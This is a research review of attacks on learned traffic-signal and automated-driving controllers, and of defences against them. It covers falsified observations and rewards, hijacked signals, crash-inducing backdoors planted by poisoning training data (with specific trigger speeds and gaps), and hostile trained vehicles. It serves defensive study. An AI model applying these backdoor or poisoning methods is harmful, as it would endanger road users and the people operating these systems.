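The detector raised the alarm within ten corrupted observations, except when the changes were tiny and on the grid. For the single intersection, it had learned normal traffic patterns from one simulated hour. Real traffic varies far more, and an accident or a football match could produce observations that look as strange as an attack.

Haydari suggests that an alarm could trigger a switch to another controller, such as MaxPressure, but did not test this. The same false counts could also mislead MaxPressure, so a fixed timetable would be safer, as long as the attacker could not alter it or control the lights directly.

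### False rewards, critical moments and invented trips

Other studies give the attacker different kinds of access. In *Robustness Analysis of Discrete State-Based Reinforcement Learning Models in Traffic Signal Control*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked the observation with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest input change that alters a neural network's output. Saleh and colleagues classify the attack as white-box and unrealizable.

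Ren, Zhang and colleagues published two black-box attacks in 2024. One of them, *Promoting or Hindering*, alters the reward. If an attacker reversed the sign of the Cologne controller's reward, training would make successful choices less likely. A less obvious attack would remove one road's queue from the reward, and the policy would then learn to neglect that road even though its observations were accurate. Saleh and colleagues classify the published attack as unrealizable because it changes an internal reward, which no vehicle message contains. An attacker inside the training system could change that reward directly.

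*Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024) describes the other attack, which targets the observations of several cooperating signals. The attacker can falsify only a limited number of observations, which makes the attack harder to notice. To choose when to falsify them, the attacker uses a threshold that changes over time and picks out the moments when a false observation should reduce total future reward the most. In SUMO simulations, the attack significantly reduced the signals' performance.

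Timing could matter more in a network than at a single intersection. In the spillback example, taking green away from an empty lane has little effect, but taking it away when the lane already holds 35 vehicles blocks the intersection behind it within about a minute. The attack depends on a well-set threshold, since a similar rule had almost no effect when Saleh and colleagues tried it in Cologne without retuning.

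Ren, Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the policy on corrupted observations. It alters as few training examples as possible while trying to keep the reward high in the worst case. Altering fewer examples should help preserve performance in normal traffic, but the policy may remain vulnerable to kinds of false data it did not encounter in training.

In *A Semi-Black-Box Approach for Falsified Trajectory Injection Attack Against Network Signal Control*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), the attacker trains an imitation of the controller and uses it to design false vehicle trajectories (series of positions and speeds) across a network of signals. Saleh and colleagues classify this attack as realizable. A fake vehicle with a complete trajectory could appear at one intersection and then, after a plausible delay, at the next, so it might evade a detector like the one by Dasgupta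 and colleagues.

At the single intersection in Cologne, Saleh and colleagues tested a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' method for choosing false data. Average waiting time rose to 15.2 seconds with up to ten fake vehicles per lane and to 27.7 seconds with up to twenty, almost the same as with Saleh and colleagues' own attack. The test used only one intersection, so it does not show how much harm false trajectories could do by reaching several signals.

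### Taking over the lights

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) comes closest to simulating an outright takeover. The experiments use grids of 25 and 100 learned signals that exchange messages. In two of the four attacks, the attacker controls the lights directly, either holding each compromised signal on one phase or coordinating several to favour one phase. In the other two, the attacker reverses the reported queues or adds random noise to the observations.

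Murimi's detector is mainly meant to find the compromised signals. It sorts observations into eight types of traffic situation, then records which phase each signal chose in each situation and what followed. A signal stuck on one phase produces an unusually simple record. The detector can also use the messages. The policy calculates how likely each signal is to use data from each neighbour, and the detector measures how far these probabilities are from an expected 20%.

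With 10% of the signals compromised, the combined detector reached an AUC of 0.843 for reversed queues on the smaller grid. On the larger grid, it reached 0.982 for both kinds of direct control. A detector using only the records of behaviour reached 0.917 for coordinated control on the smaller grid.

With three of 25 signals compromised and an AUC of 0.843, an average of about 3.5 honest signals (22 × (1 − 0.843)) look more suspicious than a typical compromised one. An operator who disconnected the three most suspicious signals would therefore often disconnect an honest one. With ten of 100 signals compromised and an AUC of 0.982, the average falls to about 1.6. Murimi gave the detector the share of signals that were compromised, which a real operator would not know.

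A patient attacker could be harder to find than one who keeps the signal on a single phase. In the spillback example, the compromised signal still uses every phase but gives one busy road half its usual green time. Its record might look fairly normal, while the longest queue could form at an uncompromised signal upstream. Murimi notes this problem with looking for the worst-performing intersection, since its congestion may have come from elsewhere.

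Murimi proposes cutting the messages between a suspicious signal and its neighbours. This stops false data from spreading, but a compromised signal can keep showing the wrong phase, so queues will still spill back. The neighbours also lose any accurate information about that intersection, just when they need data on how much room is left on the connecting roads.

None of these experiments takes over just one learned signal and measures the added delay at each of its neighbours. Murimi compromises at least a tenth of the signals at once, and the other studies alter observations, rewards or vehicle data. How much one compromised signal can harm the rest of a learned network is therefore still unknown.

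Research on broken signals gives a rough idea of how far the harm might spread. *MalLight* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) simulated a blackout at one intersection, using traffic data from New York City and fixed-time control at the other signals. Throughput fell by nearly 30% at that intersection and also fell at intersections one, two and three blocks away. An attacker could cause more harm than a blackout, because drivers must wait at a red light but can take turns at a dark one.

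Learned signals do not automatically compensate for a broken neighbour. In tests with data from Hangzhou, signal failures reduced throughput by 42.8% with a learned controller that was not designed for them, and by 13% with one that Yang and colleagues designed to handle them. In the second controller, each working signal acts to reduce its own *pressure*, the difference between an intersection's incoming and outgoing queues, plus a weighted share of the pressure at broken signals.

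Suppose a working signal has a pressure of 5, a broken one has a pressure of 20, and the weight is 0.5. The working signal's reward is −5 − 0.5 × 20 = −15. If it holds back some traffic, its own pressure might rise to 8 while the broken signal's falls to 10, for a reward of −8 − 0.5 × 10 = −13. The working signal therefore learns to let its own queue grow when this relieves the broken intersection. This could also limit the harm from a captured signal by keeping the surplus vehicles on roads where they do not block anyone else.

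But Yang and colleagues assume that the failed signals are known to the system and that their sensors still work. An attacker inside a controller might be able to falsify the sensor data as well. Neighbouring signals could then keep sending vehicles into a jam that the data did not show, or hold traffic back from an empty road that the data showed as full.

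## Backdoors that cause jams and crashes on command

A backdoor can cause harm even when every sensor reading is accurate. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted one in a simulated automated vehicle meant to prevent traffic jams. By slowing down at the right moment, the driver of the car ahead could restart a jam or make the vehicle crash into that car. The crash attack worked in all 20 randomised runs.

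### Jams with no obstacle

A jam can form without an accident, a bottleneck or a traffic light. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which evenly spaced drivers tried to hold the same speed around a circular track. Small differences in speed grew until the cars were stopping and starting in waves.

Small slowdowns grow as they pass from car to car because drivers take time to react. When a car slows slightly, the driver behind responds after the gap has already shrunk and has to brake harder to reopen it. The next driver does the same. For example, if each driver slows by 20% more than the one ahead, a drop of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.5 × 1.2¹⁰ = 3.1 m/s ten cars back, which nearly stops traffic that was moving at 3.8 m/s.

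A single vehicle can break the chain if it slows by less than the car ahead and lets the gap between them shrink. Stern and colleagues removed the waves in a field experiment with one automated vehicle that followed a simple hand-written rule. Wu and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train a simulated vehicle for the same task. Wang and colleagues adopted that set-up, a single-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles.

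The policy receives its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. Its reward has two parts, neither of which can fall below zero:

reward = (1 − speed error / desired speed) + (1 − speed change / largest possible change)

The speed error and speed change are root mean squares over all the vehicles, which give large values extra weight. The policy's reward is therefore highest when all the vehicles drive steadily at close to the desired speed. Wang and colleagues switched the policy on after 100 seconds, when waves had already formed. It smoothed them out in about 50 seconds, after which traffic moved at about 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) with gaps of around five metres.

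### Planting the harmful response

The attacker starts with this clean policy and records its actions in 80,000 ordinary situations. The attacker then adds 800 examples, about 1% of the total, that pair a chosen combination of speeds and distance with a harmful action, and retrains the network on the mixture. The network learns to copy the clean policy almost everywhere but to take the harmful action when the observation is close to the chosen combination.

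That combination is the trigger. It has to be physically possible, and it should look ordinary so that the malicious examples do not stand out. Wang and colleagues measured how far the jam trigger lay from average traffic, allowing for how speeds and distances normally vary together. The distance was 15.5, while 99% of genuine observations fell within 27.0.

The driver in front can produce the trigger because one of its three numbers is that driver's own speed. The second is the gap, which shrinks when the driver slows down, and the third is the automated vehicle's speed, which is fairly predictable in steady traffic. The numbers don't have to match the trigger exactly. In the crash test described below, the backdoor still worked when the attacker's speed was about 0.2 m/s from the centre of the trigger and the gap was about 0.2 m from it.

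### Restarting the waves

The jam attack uses two triggers, one for braking and one for accelerating. In the test, the attacker slowed to 3.64 m/s while the automated vehicle was 13.45 metres behind at 3.99 m/s. The clean policy would have accelerated at 0.18 m/s², but the backdoored policy braked at 2.1 m/s².

Five seconds later the automated vehicle was moving at 3.16 m/s and the attacker at 2.19 m/s. The second trigger made the vehicle accelerate at 0.59 m/s², although the car ahead was slower. Stop-and-go waves returned about 20 seconds after that, and some cars stopped completely.

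The hard braking probably lasted only a moment, since two seconds of it would have stopped the vehicle. The drivers behind then amplified the disturbance, as they do in an ordinary jam. Wang and colleagues note that the waves travel away from the attacker, which makes the source hard to find. When they exposed the clean policy to the same trigger, traffic stayed smooth, so the attacker's own slowing did not cause the jam.

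### Hitting the car ahead

Wang and colleagues call the second attack an insurance attack, because in many countries the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. They tested it on the single-lane ring and on a two-lane version with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the automated vehicle calms both lanes by changing between them rapidly. The conditions at the moment of the trigger were:

| | One lane | Two lanes |
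|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle's speed | 3.99 m/s | 3.80 m/s |
| Attacker's speed | 2.23 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| Gap between them | 2.17 m | 2.08 m |
| Backdoored policy | Accelerates at 0.78 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.09 m/s² |
| Clean policy | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² | Brakes at 0.98 m/s² |

On the single-lane ring, the vehicle closes on the attacker at 3.99 − 2.23 = 1.76 m/s and is speeding up. In one second it gains

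1.76 × 1 + ½ × 0.78 × 1² = 2.15 metres

which is almost the whole gap. The simulated crash came one second after the trigger, so the vehicles apparently did touch, and did not merely come within the 2.5 metres that SUMO counts as a collision by default. The difference in their speeds at impact was about 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. That is a minor collision, though it may be enough for an insurance claim. Both vehicles stopped, and everyone else on the ring had to stop behind them.

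On the two-lane ring, the backdoored policy barely accelerated but caused a crash by failing to brake. The crash blocked one lane and set off stop-and-go waves in the other. Even the clean policy had little room, since constant braking at 0.98 m/s² would have left a gap of only about six centimetres.

The 20 successful runs all used the single-lane ring, with different starting conditions. They show that the attack is reliable in that setting, but not how often it would work on other roads or with less predictable drivers.

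### How well the backdoor hides

Without the trigger, the backdoored policy earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean policy. A buyer comparing the two under normal conditions would see a difference of only 0.2%.

These averages come from three 400-second tests. Twenty minutes of driving is too little to show how often ordinary traffic would set off the backdoor by accident. Any driver who slows to about 2 m/s with the automated vehicle two metres behind could produce the crash trigger. An attacker would want a trigger that rarely occurs by chance, because an unexplained crash might lead investigators to the policy. But an unusual trigger is harder to produce on purpose and easier to spot in the training data.

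Wang and colleagues tried two existing detection methods, which look for malicious examples that stand apart from genuine ones. Both failed because the trigger examples blended in with the genuine ones. The methods also need trigger examples to analyse, which someone who buys only the finished policy may not have.

A simpler test might work on the single-lane policy, which has only three inputs, two speeds and a distance. Trying every combination of speeds up to 5 m/s and distances up to 15 metres, in steps of 0.1, takes 50 × 50 × 150 = 375,000 calculations, which a computer can do quickly. A tester could then look for cases where the vehicle accelerates towards a slower car two metres away. The two-lane policy also observes vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, so it has at least nine inputs. With 50 values for each, there are about two million billion combinations, so a tester would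 have to choose which ones to try.

### A traffic signal that serves one driver

A driving pattern can also trigger a backdoor in a traffic signal. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, a 2023 paper, describes an attack on a signal designed to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around an intersection. After the attacker drives in a particular way, the signal works to reduce only the attacker's wait. In experiments, the attack was effective and had negligible impact on normal operation.

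Suppose twelve cars on the main road have each waited 30 seconds, and the attacker has waited five seconds alone on a side road. The total waiting times are 360 seconds and 5 seconds, so a signal that compares them gives the main road a green light. Once the backdoor is active, the signal counts the main road's total as zero and gives the side road the green light.

The colluders in Monaco gained a similar advantage by each claiming to be ten cars, which a separate vehicle count could expose. The backdoor uses one real car whose movements are reported accurately, so a comparison with loop detectors would show no discrepancy.

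The policy needs data detailed enough to reveal the driving pattern. The Cologne controller receives only the length of each queue and how long its first vehicle has waited, so it could not detect most manoeuvres. A controller that receives each vehicle's position and speed could detect many more. Limits on green time would still apply if they are enforced outside the policy, so the attacker could not hold up traffic on the other roads indefinitely.

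### Newer triggers and controllers

The trigger in *Stop-and-Go* is a combination of speeds and distance at a single moment. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence, calls this an instant trigger and distinguishes it from a sequential one, which unfolds over several steps. A sequence can be much less likely to occur by accident. *Don't Watch Me* (2022) used patterns of traffic over time as triggers in attacks on learned driving policies. The attacks succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed normal performance by less than 3.1%.

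Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used a coordinated manoeuvre by two cars as the trigger. In one version, the automated vehicle suddenly turns left when both cars overtake it at the same time. A program generates the manoeuvres and checks whether each car reaches the right area within the right time. The attackers then add these drives to the training data, along with the harmful action and a false reward.

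The backdoor's trigger was a double overtaking, but at first a single passing car could also make the vehicle swerve. Chen, Feng and colleagues therefore added similar manoeuvres to the training data, paired with the correct response. This reduced the share of trips that failed after a manoeuvre resembling the trigger from 100% to between 0% and 11%, depending on the difficulty of the map.

With the real trigger, every trip failed on all three maps. Without it, the backdoored policy failed on 0%, 15% and 33% of trips on the easy, medium and hard maps, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for the clean policy. The backdoor was therefore well hidden on the easy and medium maps, but a careful buyer might notice the extra failures on the hard one. A more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes and the other overtakes, caused failures in only 56% of trips on the hard map.

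Smoothing the recorded movements before training helped against a backdoor that made the vehicle brake suddenly, cutting failures from 100% to between 21% and 31%. It did not reduce failures from the sudden left turn.

A backdoor does not require a neural network. In *BADControl* (2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered the data that engineers use to tune conventional cruise control. The resulting settings make the vehicle amplify changes in the gap ahead when those changes occur at a particular frequency. Human drivers amplify speed changes in a similar way when a jam forms on the ring.

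To use this backdoor, the attacker speeds up and slows down at the chosen rhythm. In one example, a full cycle takes about 11 seconds. An ordinary car behind the attacker copies these speed changes. The victim behind that car responds too strongly and at the wrong times until it crashes into the ordinary car, leaving the attacker's car undamaged.

Burbano and colleagues simulated this at 72 to 104 km/h with two common kinds of controller. When the attacker accelerated at no more than 3 m/s², 33% of tests with one kind and 78% with the other ended in a crash. At 3.5 to 5 m/s², every test with either kind ended in a crash. The same driving never caused a crash with clean settings. An automated search for dangerous manoeuvres found one crash in 30 runs with the first backdoored controller and none with the second, because the search always chose the action that brought the vehicles closer immediately,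 and the attack sometimes has to let the gap grow first.

They also repeated the attack in a laboratory with small robot vehicles travelling at 1 m/s. The weakest manoeuvre caused a collision in half the trials, and the two stronger ones caused a collision in every trial. There were no collisions under the clean controller.

Conventional control has the advantage that engineers can calculate how much it amplifies each rhythm, which is much harder to do for a neural network with many inputs. Burbano and colleagues used such calculations to design a defence for one of the two kinds of controller. It chooses settings that keep amplification below a limit even if an attacker has altered the tuning data, provided the alterations are small enough. In simulations with this defence, the attacker could not cause a crash.

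### Who could alter the training

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can manipulate the clean policy and supply the result to the user. *PNAct* (2025) describes how this could happen when the user outsources the training or downloads a trained policy. A city that buys a learned signal controller would be in a similar position. The attacker could be the supplier, one of its employees or someone who has broken into its systems.

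An attacker who alters only the training data needs less access. Chen, Feng and colleagues assume a malicious company that labels driving data but has no control over training. Developers do use such companies, but this attacker also adds whole drives and changes rewards, and the main experiments altered 10% of the dataset. A dishonest labeller would find it hard to hide that much from a customer who kept the original recordings.

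Poisoning a smaller share of the data can sometimes be enough. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports that altering 2.31% of the data gave the attacker almost complete control over a policy trained by imitation. The trigger was a small red patch in the image, which may be easier for a policy to learn than a manoeuvre by two cars.

Many learned signal controllers train entirely in a simulator, so an attacker has no outside recordings to poison and would have to change the simulator, the training code or the finished policy. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and Hicks (2025) argue that earlier research assumed unrealistic access to training. They propose attacks that require fewer privileges, carried out through individual components or after training has finished.

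Methods of producing the trigger have also become more realistic. According to *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), earlier attacks on reinforcement learning required the attacker to be able to change the victim's observations at will. In traffic, an attacker can change them by driving, but only where the victim can see the attacker's car. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, identify this limited visibility as a problem for attacks in which one agent's actions trigger another's backdoor. On the single-lane ring, for example, the attacker must be directly in front of the victim, because the victim's policy observes no other car.

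Most research on these backdoors uses simulation, according to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). That paper tested printed patches as triggers on a small wheeled robot and found that they worked more reliably than earlier attacks. None of this work has tested a backdoored traffic policy in a full-sized vehicle on a public road.

Planting a backdoor is difficult, but an attacker may need to do it only once. If a manufacturer installs the same policy in thousands of vehicles, anyone who knows the trigger could use it against any of them. Repairing sensor data would not stop the attack, because the data are correct.

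### From the ring to a road with emergency brakes

The ring reproduces a real cause of jams but makes the consequences look worse. The cars cannot leave or take another route, so one crash stops everyone. A wave also travels around the ring and reaches the automated vehicle again. On an open road, the vehicle mainly affects the traffic behind it, and drivers may be able to turn off or change lanes. But busy roads also have merges and traffic lights, where a short disturbance might do more damage than on the ring.

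The simulated crash also depends on the vehicle carrying out whatever the policy chooses. SUMO's standard driving model prevents collisions, so Wang and colleagues must have let the policy bypass that protection. A real vehicle could have an emergency brake that works independently of the policy. Suppose it responds half a second after the trigger, while the attacker holds a steady speed:

closing speed: 1.76 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 2.15 m/s

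remaining gap: 2.17 − (1.76 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.5²) = 1.19 metres

braking needed: 2.15² / (2 × 1.19) = 1.9 m/s²

The clean policy braked harder than this in the same test, so an independent brake that works at 14 km/h should easily prevent the crash. If it reacted 0.8 seconds late, it would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s², an emergency stop. After one second it would be too late. The brake must also be able to override the policy, and the attacker must not have tampered with it.

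Burbano and colleagues' simulated victims had no system for avoiding crashes either. In their example, the victim hit the car ahead while travelling 19 km/h faster, so earlier braking could have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The researchers suggest anomaly detection as a partial defence but did not test it.

An emergency brake would not prevent the jam attack, because that attack makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily with plenty of room ahead. A separate rule could limit braking when the gap is large, but it would have to allow braking for other hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A brake that detects vehicles ahead also would not reliably stop the sudden left turn in Chen, Feng and colleagues' experiments, because the vehicle could steer off the road with no vehicle in front of it.

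## One hostile vehicle among cooperating vehicles

A car driven by a learned policy can crash even if the policy has no backdoor, when another car behaves in ways that were absent from its training. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained one simulated car to disrupt two others at a T-junction. The two cars never hit each other before the third joined them, but afterwards both collided with other cars and left their lanes far more often.

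### How vehicles agree on who goes first

Cars must take turns where their paths cross or merge. *CoopDistill* (2026) explains that connected vehicles can share their movements and intended manoeuvres, then coordinate when and where each one proceeds. A roadside computer can set the order, or each car can follow a learned policy that responds to its neighbours.

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe an intersection that has a roadside computer instead of signals. It has eight incoming lanes, each 300 metres long, and 24 merging points where two paths meet. Each car reports its position, speed and acceleration, and the computer adds it to a queue in order of arrival. The computer then tells each car which others to let through first. Each car chooses its own acceleration, but it must keep a minimum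 distance from the car ahead in its lane and from the car before it at each merging point:

minimum distance = 1.8 seconds × own speed + 3.78 metres

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), this is 21.8 metres. If one car stops short of a merging point, the next car in the order has to wait, and so does any car that must let the waiting car through first. The delay can therefore reach roads that the stopped car never uses.

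Learned policies can also run on a roadside computer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a policy to guide three cars through an intersection without signals, with a failure rate below 0.03% when nobody attacked it. In the merging experiments below, each car runs the policy itself. The cars have no written merging order, and each relies on what it learned in training about how the others usually respond.

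One vehicle can disrupt either arrangement by sending false data, as the colluding cars in Monaco did, or by driving badly. Other vehicles' sensors might expose a false position, but a hostile driver's movements are real, so the other cars need to respond to them safely.

### A car trained to make others fail

Sharif and Marijan's experiment with their method, MAD-ARL, places one hostile car and two victim cars at a junction. The victims try to drive straight across while the hostile car turns left. Each car receives images from its own front camera and chooses among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The cars do not exchange data, so the experiment tests how learned drivers react to hostile driving, not how an attack spreads through messages.

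Sharif and Marijan trained the victims together for 610 episodes. They then froze both policies and trained the hostile car against one of them for 101 episodes, without giving it access to the victim's parameters. One version of the hostile car earned rewards for collisions and for leaving the road, and another only for leaving the road. The table gives the results for the first and second victims, averaged over 50 test episodes.

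| Test | Collisions with cars | Collisions with objects | Off-road driving | Seconds to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile car | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.28 | – |
| Collision-seeking car | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 59.7 / 28.0 |
| Same car, victims retrained | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 92.1 / 113.5 |
| Off-road car | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 13.8 / 14.5 |
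| Same car, victims retrained | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.17 | 15.2 / 14.2 |

The collision and off-road figures are average error rates within an episode, from 0 to 1, so 0.55 does not mean that 55% of trips ended in a crash. A car stuck against another might keep adding to the rate.

The car that earned nothing for collisions did more damage than the collision-seeking car. It learned to steer off the road while crossing the junction. The victim cars had never encountered this behavior, and they also left the road or drove into each other. Part of the difference may be because episodes with the collision-seeking car stopped early after a collision, which left less time for further errors.

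Sharif and Marijan then retrained the victims for 306 episodes with the hostile car present. Against the off-road car, this cut the rates of collisions with cars from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.40 to 0.07, but the first collision still came after about 15 seconds. The retrained cars mainly recovered better and drove on safely afterwards, which is little help on a real road if the first crash injures someone.

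Retraining against the collision-seeking car delayed the first collision but raised the collision rate for both victims. Sharif and Marijan explain this by saying that the victims mostly could not recover from deliberate collisions and so did not learn to avoid them.

Some of the improvement may come from extra training. After retraining, both victims left the road less often than they had before any hostile car appeared, which suggests that the original training was too short. Sharif and Marijan did not test victims given the same amount of extra training without an attacker. They also tested the retrained victims against the same hostile cars, so a newly trained attacker might find other weaknesses.

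Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied hostile driving on a simulated highway. They first trained a car among others that followed standard driving rules. It received the positions and speeds of five nearby vehicles and could speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. Next they trained hostile cars against it, with these rewards:

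| Outcome | Hostile car's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the victim crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |
| Only the hostile car crashes | −1 |

The hostile car therefore does best by provoking a crash and driving away undamaged. The victim earned less reward when it drove among these cars. Srinivasan and colleagues then trained a new policy among the hostile cars. In tests averaged over 100 runs, it earned more reward and kept driving longer than the original policy. They measured reward and survival time rather than collision rates, so the results cannot be compared with those from the T-junction.

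The victim in this experiment learned to avoid crashes only because they lowered its reward. It lost 1 point for a collision and gained 0.5 for accelerating or driving at top speed. In an earlier version with a larger reward for speed, it kept accelerating until it crashed.

### Learning to inject faults and to detect them

Bad data can cause crashes even when every car drives normally. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) simulated four connected cars where a ramp joins a single-lane highway. Each car chooses its acceleration using its own state and the positions and speeds of up to four neighbours. A fault gives one car a false position and speed for one neighbour.

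Shi and colleagues trained a fault injector and the cars' defences at the same time. The simulation randomly picks which car receives a false reading and which neighbouring car the reading describes. The injector, which receives every car's observations, chooses the size and direction of the error within a fixed limit. Its reward is the negative of the cars' total reward, so it learns to choose errors that cause crashes or delays.

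The cars' defence is a neural network with a memory of earlier readings. Real cars move smoothly, so a sudden jump in reported position suggests a fault. For each neighbouring car, the network estimates the probability that the data are wrong, as well as the car's true position and speed. The driving policy uses these estimates and the original reading to choose an acceleration. Shi and colleagues trained the network by comparing its output with the true values in the simulator. Those values would be harder to obtain on a real road.

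Two examples show how one false reading can affect the group. In the first, the injector made the car ahead appear farther away and faster than it was, and the misled car hit it two time steps later. In the second, the injector made the car ahead appear closer and slower. The misled car braked, and two others braked in turn. No cars crashed, but the last car reached the merging point well behind the leader.

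Average results over six training runs were:

| Policy and test | Runs with a collision | Time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no faults | 11.3% | 17.52 |
| Ordinary policy, learned faults | 22.9% | 17.61 |
| Improved training without memory, learned faults | 15.1% | 17.65 |
| Full method, learned faults | 12.5% | 17.60 |

The full method removed about 90% of the collisions that the faults had added, with almost no effect on merging time. But the ordinary policy crashed in about one run in nine even without faults. Shi and colleagues had deliberately made the merge difficult, with varied starting speeds, cars that accelerated differently and strict spacing requirements.

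A harder test used new injectors trained against the finished policies. Shi and colleagues chose the best of the six runs for each method. The full method's collision rate rose from 2.4% without faults to 10.1%, while the rate for the ordinary policy, which had also trained with faults, rose from 13.1% to 21.6%. The full method was still much safer, although its collision rate more than quadrupled. Merging took 17.97 steps with the full method and 18.36 with the ordinary policy.

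The detector missed 412 of 9,708 faults and raised 37 false alarms in 59,748 normal cases. Its estimates cut the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres, still most of a car's length. It also took longer to detect gradual changes. When the false position drifted by one metre per step, the detector raised the alarm only at the fourth false reading, when the error had reached four metres.

Although the fault injector is adversarial, these results concern faults rather than malicious attacks, because the injector cannot choose its target and each fault misleads only one car. A hostile vehicle could send the same false position to all its neighbours and change it smoothly enough to look real.

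The injector can also reduce the cars' reward by delaying them, so the faults it learns do not always maximize crashes. When Shi and colleagues trained the ordinary policy with random faults, learned faults caused collisions in 18.4% of test runs and random ones in 21.2%. The learned faults still did more harm overall because merging took 18.45 steps, compared with 17.39 under random faults. An attacker who cared only about crashes might therefore do more damage than these collision rates suggest.

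*SafeCoop* (2025) tested deliberate corruption of the messages between cooperating cars, each controlled by a language model that can also process images. In 32 simulated scenarios, its detector reached an F1 score of up to 67%. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of corrupted channels that the detector finds. Shi and colleagues' figures give an F1 score of about 98% for detecting faults. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a high score on faults does not guarantee a high score on deliberate corruption.

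### Trust that each vehicle has to earn

Ahmad and colleagues' defence is not learned. The roadside computer gives each vehicle a trust score between 0 and 1, based on four checks:

- whether the cars that should be able to see the vehicle report seeing it
- whether it first appeared in a plausible position
- whether its reported movement is physically possible
- whether it follows the intersection's rules, including the minimum distances

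Each check adds to a total of good or bad evidence, and older evidence gradually counts for less. The score is

trust = good evidence / (good evidence + bad evidence + a constant)

In the simulations, passing any check added 0.6 to the good evidence. Failing one added 1,000, 100, 50 or 1 to the bad evidence, in the order listed above. Suppose the constant is 1 and a car has 24 points of good evidence and no bad evidence. Its trust is 24/25, or 0.96. If other cars then fail to see it where it claims to be, its trust falls to 24/1,025, or about 0.02. Breaking a single rule would lower it only to 24/26, or about 0.92.

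A vehicle's trust score determines how much other cars rely on it. Suppose car A crosses a merging point first, followed by a fake car F and then car B. B normally keeps its distance only from F, because F should be keeping its distance from A. If F reports that it has moved up to A, B can follow it and hit A. Once F's trust falls below 0.9, B must also keep its distance from A. If A's trust is below 0.9 too, the computer makes B keep its distance from cars farther ahead as well, until it reaches one whose trust is at least 0.9.

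In Ahmad and colleagues' example simulations, a fake car could cause a rear-end collision and a collision at a merging point. The trust rule prevented both. Ahmad and colleagues also prove that the rule prevents collisions caused by an adversary, assuming that adversaries do not try to hit anyone themselves. The proof therefore covers fake cars, but not a real driver who tries to collide, like the one at the T-junction.

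To prevent jams, the computer can also change the crossing order. It moves vehicles with very low trust towards the back of the queue, which reduced real cars' average travel time when between 2% and 15% of vehicles were fake. The change has to come early enough for everyone to stop. At the simulation's top speed of 108 km/h and its maximum braking of 5.886 m/s², a car needs

30² / (2 × 5.886) + 3.78 = 80 metres

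A separate rule gives lower priority to lanes containing real cars that drive unusually slowly, perhaps because of a fault. With two to eight such cars, the average trip took between 270 and about 300 seconds under the first-come, first-served order, and at most 74 seconds under the lane rule. This was the largest improvement in the study, but it came from handling slow cars rather than malicious ones. The rule also gives lower priority to drivers stuck behind a slow car.

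### Does learning cause the collisions?

Vehicles driven by learned policies often crash even without an attacker, but so do some that follow hand-written rules. *Trust-MARL* (2025) simulated highway merging in dense traffic with every vehicle connected. The collision rate was 5.2% with hand-written rules, 4% with learned policies that did not explicitly coordinate, and 2.5% with learned policies that accounted for the level of trust between vehicles. *CARGO* (2026), which also used learning, reduced crashes in dense traffic by 56% compared with the safest earlier method it tested. Better coordination can therefore prevent collisions, but neither method eliminated the risk.

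Sharif and Marijan do not describe a safety layer, such as an independent emergency brake, that could override the policy, and Shi and colleagues leave safety verification to future work. Their experiments therefore cannot show how many of the crashes such a layer would have prevented.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) tested the same learned policies with and without a safety layer. Every tenth of a second, each car broadcasts its state and planned route. The safety layer then checks whether all the cars could still brake to a stop without a collision after the policy's next action. If not, it changes the action as little as possible to make it safe. If it cannot find a safe change, the car brakes.

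On simulated maps of a real roundabout and intersection, the safety layer reduced collisions from 1.39 per kilometre to zero and raised the number of vehicles reaching their exits from 0.87 to 1.20 a second. Xu and colleagues had deliberately used policies from early in training, but without the layer, fully trained policies with the same reward still crashed 0.86 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 1.27 times on the other. The collisions in this experiment were therefore mainly due to the missing safety layer. The layer's design also matters, since versions that checked only one step ahead still allowed 0.25 to 1.22 collisions per kilometre.

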